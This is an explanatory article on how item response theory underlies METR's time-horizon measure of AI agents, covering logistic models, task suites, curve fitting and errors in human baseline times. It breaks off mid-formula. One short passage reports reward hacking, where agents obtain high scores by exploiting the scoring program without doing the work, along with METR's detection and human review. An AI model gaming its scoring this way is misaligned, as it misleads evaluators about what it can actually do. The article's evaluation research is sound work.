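# Item response methods for AI task suites: estimating an agent's time horizon from pass and fail outcomes

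## Item response models and timed task suites

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating a person's ability from right and wrong answers to questions of differing difficulty. Psychometricians, who measure mental traits, have developed it since the 1940s, and many large testing programmes use it to build and score exams. Since 2025 METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has used an adapted form of it to test AI agents, which are AI systems together with the software that lets them act. The questions are mostly programming tasks that skilled people have also attempted while being timed. METR uses the agents' successes and failures to estimate each agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%.

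The simplest way to score a test is to count the right answers, but the count depends on the questions as much as on the person. In an example from Baker's *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001), a standard introduction, Examinee 9 gets 4 out of 10 on one test and 7 out of 10 on an easier test of the same trait, with the same true ability both times. AI benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, argues that agents saturate each new benchmark faster than the last, and that there was no good way to compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a 2025 agent on one scale.

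Item response theory models individual answers instead of the total score. It assigns each person an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale, and the probability of a right answer depends on the difference between the two.

### The logistic models

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). Even odds have a logit of 0, a probability of 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 has a logit of about −2.2. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1 while logits run over the whole number line, so logits are easier to add and subtract. The logistic function turns a logit x back into a probability:

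p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Its graph is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest where p is 0.5.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model of the family in the 1960s. In the Rasch model, also known as the one-parameter model, the logit of success is ability minus difficulty. With θ for ability and b for difficulty,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. Take two test-takers, Ana with ability 1 and Ben with ability 0, and three questions with difficulties −1, 0 and 2. Ana's logit on the hardest question is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e), or 27%. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

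| | Easy question (−1) | Middle question (0) | Hard question (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (ability 1) | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Ben (ability 0) | 73% | 50% | 12% |

Suppose Ben takes a test made up of the easy and middle questions, and Ana takes one made up of the middle and hard questions. Ben's expected score is 62% and Ana's is 50%, although Ana is more likely than Ben to answer each question in the table correctly. An examiner who knows how difficult the questions are can correct for the difference between the tests and rank Ana above Ben.

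The Rasch model assumes that all questions separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model gives each question its own slope, a, which psychometricians call discrimination:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ben's chance of passing the middle question is 50% whatever the slope, because his ability equals its difficulty. Ana's chance is 62% with a slope of 0.5, 73% with a slope of 1 and 88% with a slope of 2. A steep question separates test-takers well only near its own difficulty, because nearly everyone far above that level passes and nearly everyone far below it fails. Curves with different slopes also cross, so one question can be harder than another for weak test-takers but easier for strong ones. Under the Rasch model, everyone with the same number of right answers gets the same ability estimate, while under the two-parameter model the estimate depends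 on which questions they got right.

Published slopes are not all on the same scale. *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989) multiplies the slope by 1.7, a convention that brings the logistic curve close to the one based on the normal distribution. Baker omits this constant, so a slope of 1 in Harris's notation is a slope of 1.7 in Baker's.

Neither formula allows for lucky guesses. In 1968 the statistician Alan Birnbaum added a floor, c, the chance of getting the question right by guessing alone:

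P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If the hard question is multiple choice with four options, c is about 0.25. Ben's chance then rises from 12% to 34% and Ana's from 27% to 45%. The floor also changes what difficulty means, because a person whose ability equals the question's difficulty now succeeds with probability (1 + c)/2, here 62.5%. This three-parameter model needs more data than the others, and according to *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020), its results are usually close to those of the two-parameter model.

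All of these models assume that one number per person captures everything relevant about that person. Livingston gives the example of a history test with separate groups of questions on government, technology and the arts, which violates the assumption but might still be close enough to one-dimensional for the method to work. Harris thinks real tests seldom, if ever, meet the assumption. There is some evidence that it is tolerable for AI agents. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between agents in the tasks they complete, though part of that correlation must come from long tasks being hard for every agent.

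In ordinary testing, nobody knows the question difficulties in advance, so the analyst has to estimate them from the same answers as the abilities. Birnbaum's procedure, as Baker describes it, alternates between the two. It holds provisional abilities fixed and finds the question parameters that make the observed answers most probable, then holds those parameters fixed and re-estimates the abilities, repeating until the estimates stabilize. The procedure cannot estimate an ability from a perfect score, because a higher ability always fits that score better. In Baker's example, the analyst therefore has to remove Examinee 16, who answers all ten questions of the first test correctly.

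The procedure also needs many test-takers. Livingston puts the minimum at about 150 responses per question for the one-parameter model and 250 for the two-parameter model, and many experts would ask for more. METR's 2025 paper had sixteen agents. Running each agent on a task many times gives a more precise estimate of that agent's success rate, but it doesn't add agents of other abilities. Task difficulties estimated from so few agents would be unreliable, which is one practical reason to get them from another source.

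### A scale without a natural unit

The zero and unit of an ability scale are conventions. If we add 10 to every ability and difficulty in the example, Ana moves to 11, Ben to 10 and the hard question to 12. Ana's logit on that question is still 11 − 12 = −1, and her chance is still 27%. Every other cell of the table is unchanged too, so both versions of the numbers fit any set of answers equally well. The predictions also stay the same if we double all abilities and difficulties and halve every slope.

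Each program needs a convention for where to put zero on the ability scale. LOGIST, which Harris uses, puts it at the average ability of the test-takers and scales abilities to have a standard deviation of one. BICAL, the program behind Baker's example, puts zero at the average difficulty of the questions. Examinee 9 has an estimated ability of −0.42 on the first test and +1.02 on the easier one. Luck can have a large effect on an estimate from ten answers, but much of the gap arises because each analysis set zero at the average difficulty of its own questions. Comparing the two estimates requires linking the scales, for example through the people who took both tests.

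A testing organisation can also tie the scale to something outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier case. Its developers chose two familiar kinds of text as fixed points, the way Celsius used freezing and boiling water. Children's first primers, with an average difficulty of −3.3 logits, got the value 200, and encyclopedia articles, at +2.3 logits, got about 1200. The conversion is

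Lexile measure = (difficulty in logits + 3.3) × 180 + 200

A formula based on sentence length and word frequency predicts the difficulty of a passage before anyone has read it. Readers go on the same scale, and a reader at 1000 should correctly answer 75% of the questions on a text at 1000. Using 75% rather than 50% is another convention. The formula works for continuous prose but fails for poems, recipes and menus.

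Kwa and colleagues use the time a task takes humans as its difficulty rating, whereas standard item response theory estimates difficulty from the test-takers' answers. The human time is usually the geometric mean of the times that successful baseliners (skilled people whom METR times on a task) needed to finish the task. An agent's ability is then measured in minutes or hours, as the human time at which its probability of success is 50%. Nguyen and Fithian regard anchoring the scale to human time as the key idea of METR's method. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory but has no such anchor. The index can therefore merge many benchmarks, including ones without human times, but its units have no meaning outside the index.

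METR's method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Classical models don't need this assumption because they estimate difficulty from the agents' own results. If a task takes people an hour but is easy for agents, a classical model will rate it as easy, while METR's method will still treat it as a one-hour task.

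### The tasks

The 2025 task suite has 170 tasks from three sources. The largest is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, all with a nominal length of eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 tasks itself and called them software atomic actions, or SWAA: single steps such as choosing the right file or completing one word of code, which take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR needed these because early language models such as GPT-2 fail nearly everything longer. Kwa and colleagues give five examples across the range:

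| Human time | Task family | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | find_shell_script | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | wikipedia_research | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | oxdna_simple | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | munge_data | Write a Python script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from example files |
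| 8 hours | cuda_backtesting | Rewrite parts of a trading simulator for a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up |

An agent that picks at random passes the three-second task a quarter of the time. METR's formula has no guessing floor, so some of the weakest agents' apparent ability on the shortest tasks may be luck. Horizons between 15 seconds and four minutes are also hard to measure because few tasks fall in that range. The SWAA tasks cluster between two and 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes.

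Keeping only the questions that current AI systems get wrong, as many benchmark builders do, would damage the suite by filling it with tasks that are unusually hard for agents given their length. METR's staff wrote the SWAA tasks before running any AI system on them, and HCAST aimed for realistic work instead of maximum difficulty. People had also completed every task at least once, so none were impossible.

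A task's length is meaningful only if the task is a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its estimates, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split it up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

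Some tasks are closely related. In HCAST's crossword family, for example, one task is to produce a 3-by-3 puzzle and another is to produce a 5-by-5. An agent that can do one can probably do the other, so ten crossword tasks provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore groups tasks into families, 46 in the HCAST portion and five in SWAA, and gives tasks from large families less weight.

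### From scores to pass or fail

An exam candidate normally answers each question once, but an evaluator can have an agent start the same task from scratch any number of times, and the result may differ each time. METR ran each agent about eight times on each task for the 2025 paper and now runs it six times. At the end of each run, a program in the task environment computes a score, which lies between 0 and 1 for HCAST tasks.

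The logistic models above need each run to be scored as a success or a failure. SWAA tasks and many HCAST tasks already have only those two outcomes. For an HCAST task with a continuous score, a run passes if it reaches the target score that the human baseliners were also trying to reach. RE-Bench baseliners had no such target and were given eight hours to score as high as they could, so METR set the passing score at the average score of human attempts lasting between seven and nine hours. Those baseliners had access to AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the human scores, which would make the passing score too high.

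Thresholds discard information, because a run that falls just short of the target counts the same as one that achieves nothing. Item response theory has models for partial credit, which, as Livingston explains, estimate a separate curve for each possible score above the lowest. METR's approach is simpler, and it defines success relative to what people achieved on the same task.

Automatic scoring is also vulnerable to reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work. METR searches for suspect runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Human reviewers then decide whether to change the score, so the binary scores in the data include some human judgment.

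### The enlarged suite

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original suite. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, for a total of 228 tasks, among which Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families. METR also revised the wording, the human time or both for 53 existing tasks. Most of the removals and rewrites dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

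The new suite changed the estimates, some of them substantially. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR attributes these changes mainly to the different tasks and to random noise between runs, and thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Anchoring gives the scale a fixed unit, but the estimate still depends on which tasks are in the suite, as examinee 9's raw score did.

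Agents have since become too capable for this version as well, and in May 2026 METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are estimated to take humans far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one task that calls for judgment, agents design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers score the results themselves.

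## Fitting a time horizon to pass and fail outcomes

Once every task has a human time and every run is a pass or a fail, METR fits a curve to each agent's results, showing how the agent's probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve's formula is the two-parameter model with three changes.

### Adapting the two-parameter model

With σ for the logistic function, agents as the test-takers and tasks as the questions, the two-parameter model is

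P(success) = σ(a_task × (θ_agent − b_task))

where θ is ability, b difficulty and a the slope. Instead of estimating b from the results, Kwa and colleagues set it to log t_task, the logarithm of the task's human time. On this scale, going from 10 minutes to 20 is as big a step as going from one hour to two.

Ability has to be on the same scale as difficulty, so it is also the logarithm of a time, log h_agent. When a task's human time equals h_agent, the two logarithms cancel and the modeled probability of success is σ(0) = 0.5, so h_agent is the agent's 50% time horizon.

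The third change is to give the slope to the agent instead of the task. With β for the new slope, METR's model is

p = σ(β_agent × (log h_agent − log t_task))

This slope measures how quickly one agent's success rate drops as tasks get longer. The idea has a precedent in psychometrics. *Person Fit and Person Reliability* credits Lumsden (1980) with treating the slope as a property of the person, though it adds that few researchers have tried to quantify it.

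Kwa and colleagues moved the slope from tasks to agents partly because they had far fewer agents than tasks. With 16 agents and 170 tasks, the two-parameter model has one ability parameter per agent and two parameters per task, for a total of 356. METR's version has two parameters per agent, for a total of 32.

When each agent has its own slope, the ranking of agents can depend on the success rate used to define the horizon. If one agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, and another has a 50% horizon of 80 minutes and a slope of 0.7, the second ranks higher at 50%. At 80%, the first ranks higher, with a horizon of 15 minutes compared with 11 for the second. Some reanalyses give all agents the same slope, which keeps the ranking the same at every success rate.

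### The fit, step by step

METR first computes the agent's success rate, S_t, on each task. An agent that passes four runs out of six has a success rate of 0.67. Because the fit uses rates instead of counts, a task with eight runs has no more influence than one with six.

Kwa and colleagues also tried averaging the raw scores instead of converting them to pass or fail. This gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, compared with about one hour in the standard fit. They think the raw scores overstate the horizons of recent agents, because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of 0.5 than to match human performance in half the runs.

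Each task then gets a weight, w_t, equal to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A task that is the only one in its family has a weight of 1. Each task in a family of four has a weight of 1/2, so the family counts as two tasks, and a family of 16 counts as four. Large families still have more influence than small ones, but their influence grows more slowly than their size.

Nguyen and Fithian call this rule a heuristic that compromises between two goals. Weighting all tasks equally estimates how an agent would do on a task drawn at random from the suite, while weighting by 1/n estimates how it would do on a task from a randomly drawn family. METR's square-root weighting falls between the two and doesn't correspond to either kind of draw. Kwa and colleagues tried both alternatives and found that the growth trend across agents barely depends on the choice.

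*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's formula to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems but omits METR's weights, since it treats each problem as a separate unit.

The next step is to measure how well a candidate pair of values for h and β matches the results. The measure is the weighted log-likelihood:

log L = Σ w_t × [S_t log p_t + (1 − S_t) log(1 − p_t)]

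Here p_t is the success probability that the formula gives for task t, and the sum runs over all tasks. The total is at most zero, and better predictions bring it closer to zero. Confident wrong predictions lower it the most. If an agent fails a task every time, a predicted success probability of 50% contributes −0.69, and one of 99% contributes −4.6.

A computer then searches for the h and β that make the total as large as possible. It does this for one agent at a time, since each agent's likelihood depends only on its own two numbers. Until March 2026, METR's program also penalised steep slopes. METR now considers this a mistake, as it explained that month in a note on its modelling assumptions. The fit doesn't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian stress this because it means the model doesn't assume the exponential growth of horizons over time.

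The likelihood treats every run as independent once the task's length is known, which is clearly wrong. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the runs were independent and the fitted probabilities were right, an agent's runs on a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data they do so 83% of the time. This is usually because an agent either can do a particular task or can't, so a sixth run adds little to the first five. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the success curve may still be about right. The error would matter more for a confidence interval calculated from the likelihood, but METR gets its intervals by resampling the data.

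METR's code models the logit of success as an intercept minus a slope times log₂ of the human time in minutes. The horizon is the human time at which the logit is zero, so its base-2 logarithm is the intercept divided by the slope. A forum post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, lists the fitted values for the agents in METR's original data. OpenAI's o1 has an intercept of 2.70 and a slope of 0.51. Dividing gives 5.29, so the horizon is 2^5.29 = 39 minutes, which matches the value Kwa and colleagues report.

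The rest of this section uses natural logarithms, so we divide each base-2 slope by 0.693. o1's slope becomes 0.74, and the slopes of the other AI agents in the post range from 0.71 to 1.13.

### Horizons at other success rates

The fitted curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate. Let t_p be the human time at which an agent succeeds with probability p. Taking the logit of both sides of METR's formula gives

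log(p/(1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t_p)

Solving for t_p,

t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5, (1 − p)/p is 1, so t_p equals h, the 50% horizon. At p = 0.8, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). The ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on its slope, β.

OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon in the 2025 paper, 110 minutes (by March 2026, METR's longest estimate was about 12 hours). With that horizon and an illustrative slope of 0.9, the 80% horizon is 110 × 4^(−1/0.9) = 110 × 0.214, or about 24 minutes. For an eight-hour task, the logit is 0.9 × log(110/480) = −1.33, so the predicted chance of success is about 21%.

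Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−β), or 0.54 in this example. Success falls from 50% at 110 minutes to 35% at 220 minutes and 22% at 440. If the slope β is exactly 1, the odds of success equal the horizon h divided by the task length t, so an agent with a one-hour horizon has odds of one to three on a three-hour task.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. By the formula, that corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. With a flatter curve, such as one with a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 16 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

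The formula's horizon estimates become less trustworthy for success rates near 0 or 1. In the o3 example, the 95% horizon is about four minutes and the 99% horizon is about 40 seconds, but both numbers depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of errors, even a perfect agent would never reach 99% success, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

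### How far one outcome moves the estimate

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks six times each. Each task belongs to a different family, so every weight is 1. The best-fitting curve has a horizon of 32 minutes and a slope of 0.97.

| Human time | Passes out of 6 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 | 94% |
| 8 minutes | 4 | 79% |
| 32 minutes | 3 | 50% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 2 | 21% |
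| 8 hours 32 minutes | 0 | 6% |

The log-likelihood for this curve is −2.18. If we move the horizon to 64 minutes and keep the slope, the prediction for the fourth task improves to 34%, against an observed 33%. But the predictions for the 8-minute, 32-minute and longest tasks get worse, and the log-likelihood falls to −2.34.

Now change one result at a time and refit the curve:

| Change to the results | 50% horizon | Slope | 80% horizon |
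|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 min | 0.97 | 7.7 min |
| One more pass on the 32-minute task | 41 min | 0.98 | 10.0 min |
| One pass on the longest task | 42 min | 0.74 | 6.4 min |
| One failure on the 2-minute task | 24 min | 0.74 | 3.7 min |
| All six runs pass on the task of 2 hours 8 minutes | 104 min | 0.62 | 11.2 min |

One extra pass on the 32-minute task raises the horizon by more than a quarter. A pass on the longest task raises it slightly more but also flattens the curve, so the 80% horizon falls from 7.7 minutes to 6.4 even though the agent did strictly better. METR warns about this effect in its January note. The curve has only two parameters, so better results on tasks that an agent passes only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon.

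The failure on the two-minute task lowers the estimated horizon by about a quarter, even though the task is much shorter than the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The original curve gave the agent a 94% chance of passing that task, so the failure has a large effect on the fit.

An agent's runs on the same task tend to agree, so the last row shows more realistically how luck in choosing tasks affects the result. If the agent had happened to find this one two-hour task easy, its estimated horizon would have more than tripled. Each task matters much less in a suite of 228. But only 31 of those tasks are eight hours or longer, so a strong agent's estimated horizon can still depend heavily on a few of them.

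### What the design gains and loses

The design gives a result in minutes or hours. It also lets METR fit each agent separately, so adding a new agent doesn't change the estimates for earlier ones as long as the tasks stay the same. In a joint analysis, a new agent's results would change the estimated task difficulties, and therefore the ability estimates for the other agents.

The method also takes little compute, which matters because reproducing METR's analysis requires about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for confidence intervals. METR says it also kept to two parameters because that makes the method easier to understand.

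In exchange, METR learns nothing about individual tasks from the fit. In a two-parameter analysis, a slope near zero would show that strong and weak agents pass a task equally often, which could be a sign of faulty scoring. METR's model doesn't estimate a slope for each task. An analyst can still compare each task's observed success rate with the curve's prediction, as Kwa and colleagues do when they study why some tasks are harder than their length suggests. They also acknowledge losing tools such as the Fisher information function, which shows how much a question contributes to measuring ability at each level. Test designers use it to pick short sets of informative questions.

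In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated each task's difficulty without using human times. They fitted a standard two-parameter model to results from METR's suite and several other benchmarks, then compared the estimated difficulties with human times. On METR's tasks, a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81, meaning that it accounted for about four fifths of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task that took humans about 2.3 times as long.

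This approach can estimate the difficulty of tasks that nobody has timed, but it needs results from many AI systems. Liu and colleagues had to leave out cybersecurity tasks that no system solved, because the difficulty estimates for those tasks would have been unreliable. METR can include such tasks if it has a human completion time for them.

### Item response theory or logistic regression

Kwa and colleagues say only that item response theory inspired their method, while Nguyen and Fithian describe the method as an application of it. The calculation is ordinary logistic regression, so anyone with the human times, the family sizes and one agent's results could reproduce that agent's horizon without knowing item response theory. Item response models are distinctive because they include an unobserved difficulty for each question, shared by everyone who answers it, and METR's model has no such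 parameter.

Explanatory item response theory predicts a question's difficulty from its known features. A typical model of this kind allows a question to be harder or easier than predicted. METR's model can be seen as the extreme case where a single feature, human time, completely determines difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model that drops this restriction and gives each task its own difficulty. After rescaling, its ability estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The check isn't fully independent, because it uses the same results and draws on human times to estimate the difficulties. Still, it suggests that a proper item response model would order and space the agents much as METR does.

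It therefore seems fair to call the method logistic regression with a psychometric interpretation, which adds the claim that h measures an agent's ability. The fit alone can't establish this claim because it assumes that human time measures difficulty.

### What a horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work on its own. According to METR's page of estimates, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, mainly because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go and need to look up less.

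An agent can fail tasks shorter than its horizon and pass longer ones. In the o3 example, the agent would fail more than a third of one-hour tasks and about a quarter of half-hour tasks, but pass about a fifth of eight-hour ones. The January note points out that some work is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if mistakes are serious or hard to spot. It adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work can be automated, because an agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

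According to METR, a 50% success rate at a given task length reflects a mix of tasks the agent always passes, tasks it always fails, and tasks it passes only some of the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the original suite. Among tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses an agent for the same kind of task every day could therefore see it succeed almost always or almost never.

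An agent with an eight-hour horizon passes half of all eight-hour tasks, which a person given eight hours for each task might not do. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human baseliners, who could be paid for up to eight hours on a task, they got a horizon of only about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged baseliners to give up early on tasks that were going badly.

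In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP), METR researcher David Rein says the time horizon is meant to leave out expertise as far as possible. METR times people who already have the relevant skills, which it hopes captures something closer to the number of steps a task takes. A long horizon is therefore different from the ability to solve problems that few people can. Rein gives the example that AI systems could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems while still struggling with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight.

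## Human completion time as the measure of difficulty

METR's formula treats every task's human time as exact, but each time comes from a few timed attempts or, for most of the longest tasks, from someone's estimate. Errors in these times carry over into the horizons, because a horizon is also a human time.

### Timing the baseliners

The baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to Kwa and colleagues, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than other baseliners. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Nguyen and Fithian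 count about four attempts for a typical task in Time Horizon 1.1.

This setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much for SWAA tasks that take two seconds. METR employees did those tasks in a web app that stops the clock as soon as they choose an answer.

Overhead affects somewhat longer tasks too. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Much of the human time for such a task may therefore have little to do with its difficulty.

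METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one baseliner takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. Different people's times for the same task are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), so a single slow person can raise the ordinary average a lot. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. Switching to the ordinary average would increase estimated task lengths by about 25%, according to METR's January note.

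### Lengths without a baseline

METR has no usable baseline for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 (about 66), either because nobody attempted them or because too few people completed them. A researcher estimates the length of each of these tasks, sometimes after consulting an expert. The evidence can include test runs that didn't follow the baselining rules and measured times for similar tasks.

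Of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, only five have measured human completion times and the rest have estimates, as METR acknowledged when it released the suite.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how one of these estimates was made. No baseliner completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the reported time was longer. The contributor trusts the tester but not the incentive, and notes that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version. One of METR's authors replied that they too would have liked baselines for every task, but that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining.

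When the contributor reran METR's analysis without the tasks with estimated lengths, the trend hardly changed. One likely reason is that the agents of early 2025 never passed most of those tasks. If an agent with a 40-minute horizon fails a task, changing the task's length from 10 hours to 18 barely affects the fit.

Task lengths matter more once agents start passing long tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the agent's estimated horizon of about 12 hours literally, partly because the lengths of so many long tasks are guesses.

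### Ignoring failed attempts

For the 2025 paper, METR used 286 successful HCAST attempts out of about 460. It dropped the failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

Kwa and colleagues ignored baseliners' failures for two reasons. METR would have needed many more attempts to find out how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent. Many baseliners also seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to agents. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps from boredom.

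Counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish, after two, three and four hours, and the other two give up after five. METR's method, which counts only the three successes, gives a length of 2.9 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed more than five hours, the median time for all five people is four hours.

The bias is largest for long tasks, on which baseliners often succeed less than half the time. METR also stopped most attempts at around eight hours. The HCAST contributor illustrates the effect with two imaginary tasks, one that takes between one and 10 hours and another that takes between one and 100, with all times in each range equally likely. People who finish within eight hours would have similar times on both tasks, so METR would assign the tasks about the same length, even though 22% of people would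 run out of time on the first and 93% on the second.

One alternative is survival analysis, which treats a failed attempt of five hours as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. METR acknowledged in its January note that this would increase the measured lengths. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR is right that people often quit for reasons unrelated to the task, the true bias is probably smaller.

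The same question affects comparisons between agents and people. METR attributes the baseliners' short time horizon, about an hour and a half, to its payment scheme, which it designed to get as many successful baselines as possible. Contractors could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or leaving a task for a more promising one.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the human baseliners' success curve, so that an agent's horizon is the longest task length at which it is more reliable than the baseliners. By this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But if the payment scheme made baseliners give up on long tasks, the human curve is too low at those lengths, and agents will appear to overtake people sooner than they really do.

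### Newcomers and maintainers

Human time also depends on how well the person knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this by comparing contract baseliners with maintainers on a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories. On the four issues with times for both groups, the maintainers took five to 20 minutes and the baseliners took 69 to 113 minutes. The baseliners were five to 18 times slower, and one of their solutions still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

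The simplest issue for the maintainers was adding comments to ten Python files, which took them less than five minutes but took a baseliner 93 minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed at it in all of their roughly 30 combined runs. Those failures would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one, since the longest horizon among the three was o1's 39 minutes. Across the issues, the agents' results were reasonably consistent with the baseliners' times and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

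This suggests horizons correspond better to the working time of a skilled newcomer than to that of an experienced employee. On issues like these, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between seven and 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. The evidence is thin, though, and the agents and baseliners struggled for different reasons. Baseliners often didn't know the project's tools, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the codebase.

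The gap should be smaller on METR's main suite, because METR designed those tasks to require little background knowledge. Missing context lengthens the measured task times, but METR's baseliners are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens them. Engineers at leading AI companies would be faster still.

### How random errors affect the fit

Random errors in the task lengths would distort the fit even if the lengths were right on average. Alexander Barry measured these errors for METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. Barry measured how much baseliners vary by comparing successful attempts at the same task, and measured errors in the estimates using tasks that were estimated first and successfully baselined later.

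About 80% of individual baseline times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging reduces the error, so the geometric mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. The estimates may be less accurate than the 80% figure suggests, because Barry recalled hearing, in a forum comment, that for some tasks only 60% of them were within a factor of three of the baseliners' average.

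Errors in recorded task lengths can make an agent's success rate appear to fall more gradually than it does. If an agent passes every task shorter than an hour and fails every longer one, its success rate plotted against the true lengths drops from 100% to 0% at one hour. But if some 40-minute tasks are recorded as 90 minutes, and some 90-minute tasks as 40, the agent will appear to pass some long tasks and fail some short ones, so its success rate plotted against the recorded lengths will fall gradually.

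Errors in the lengths therefore make the fitted slope too shallow. If s is the standard deviation of the errors in log length, and the tasks are spread evenly over a wide range of log lengths, then approximately

fitted slope = β / √(1 + πβ²s²/8)

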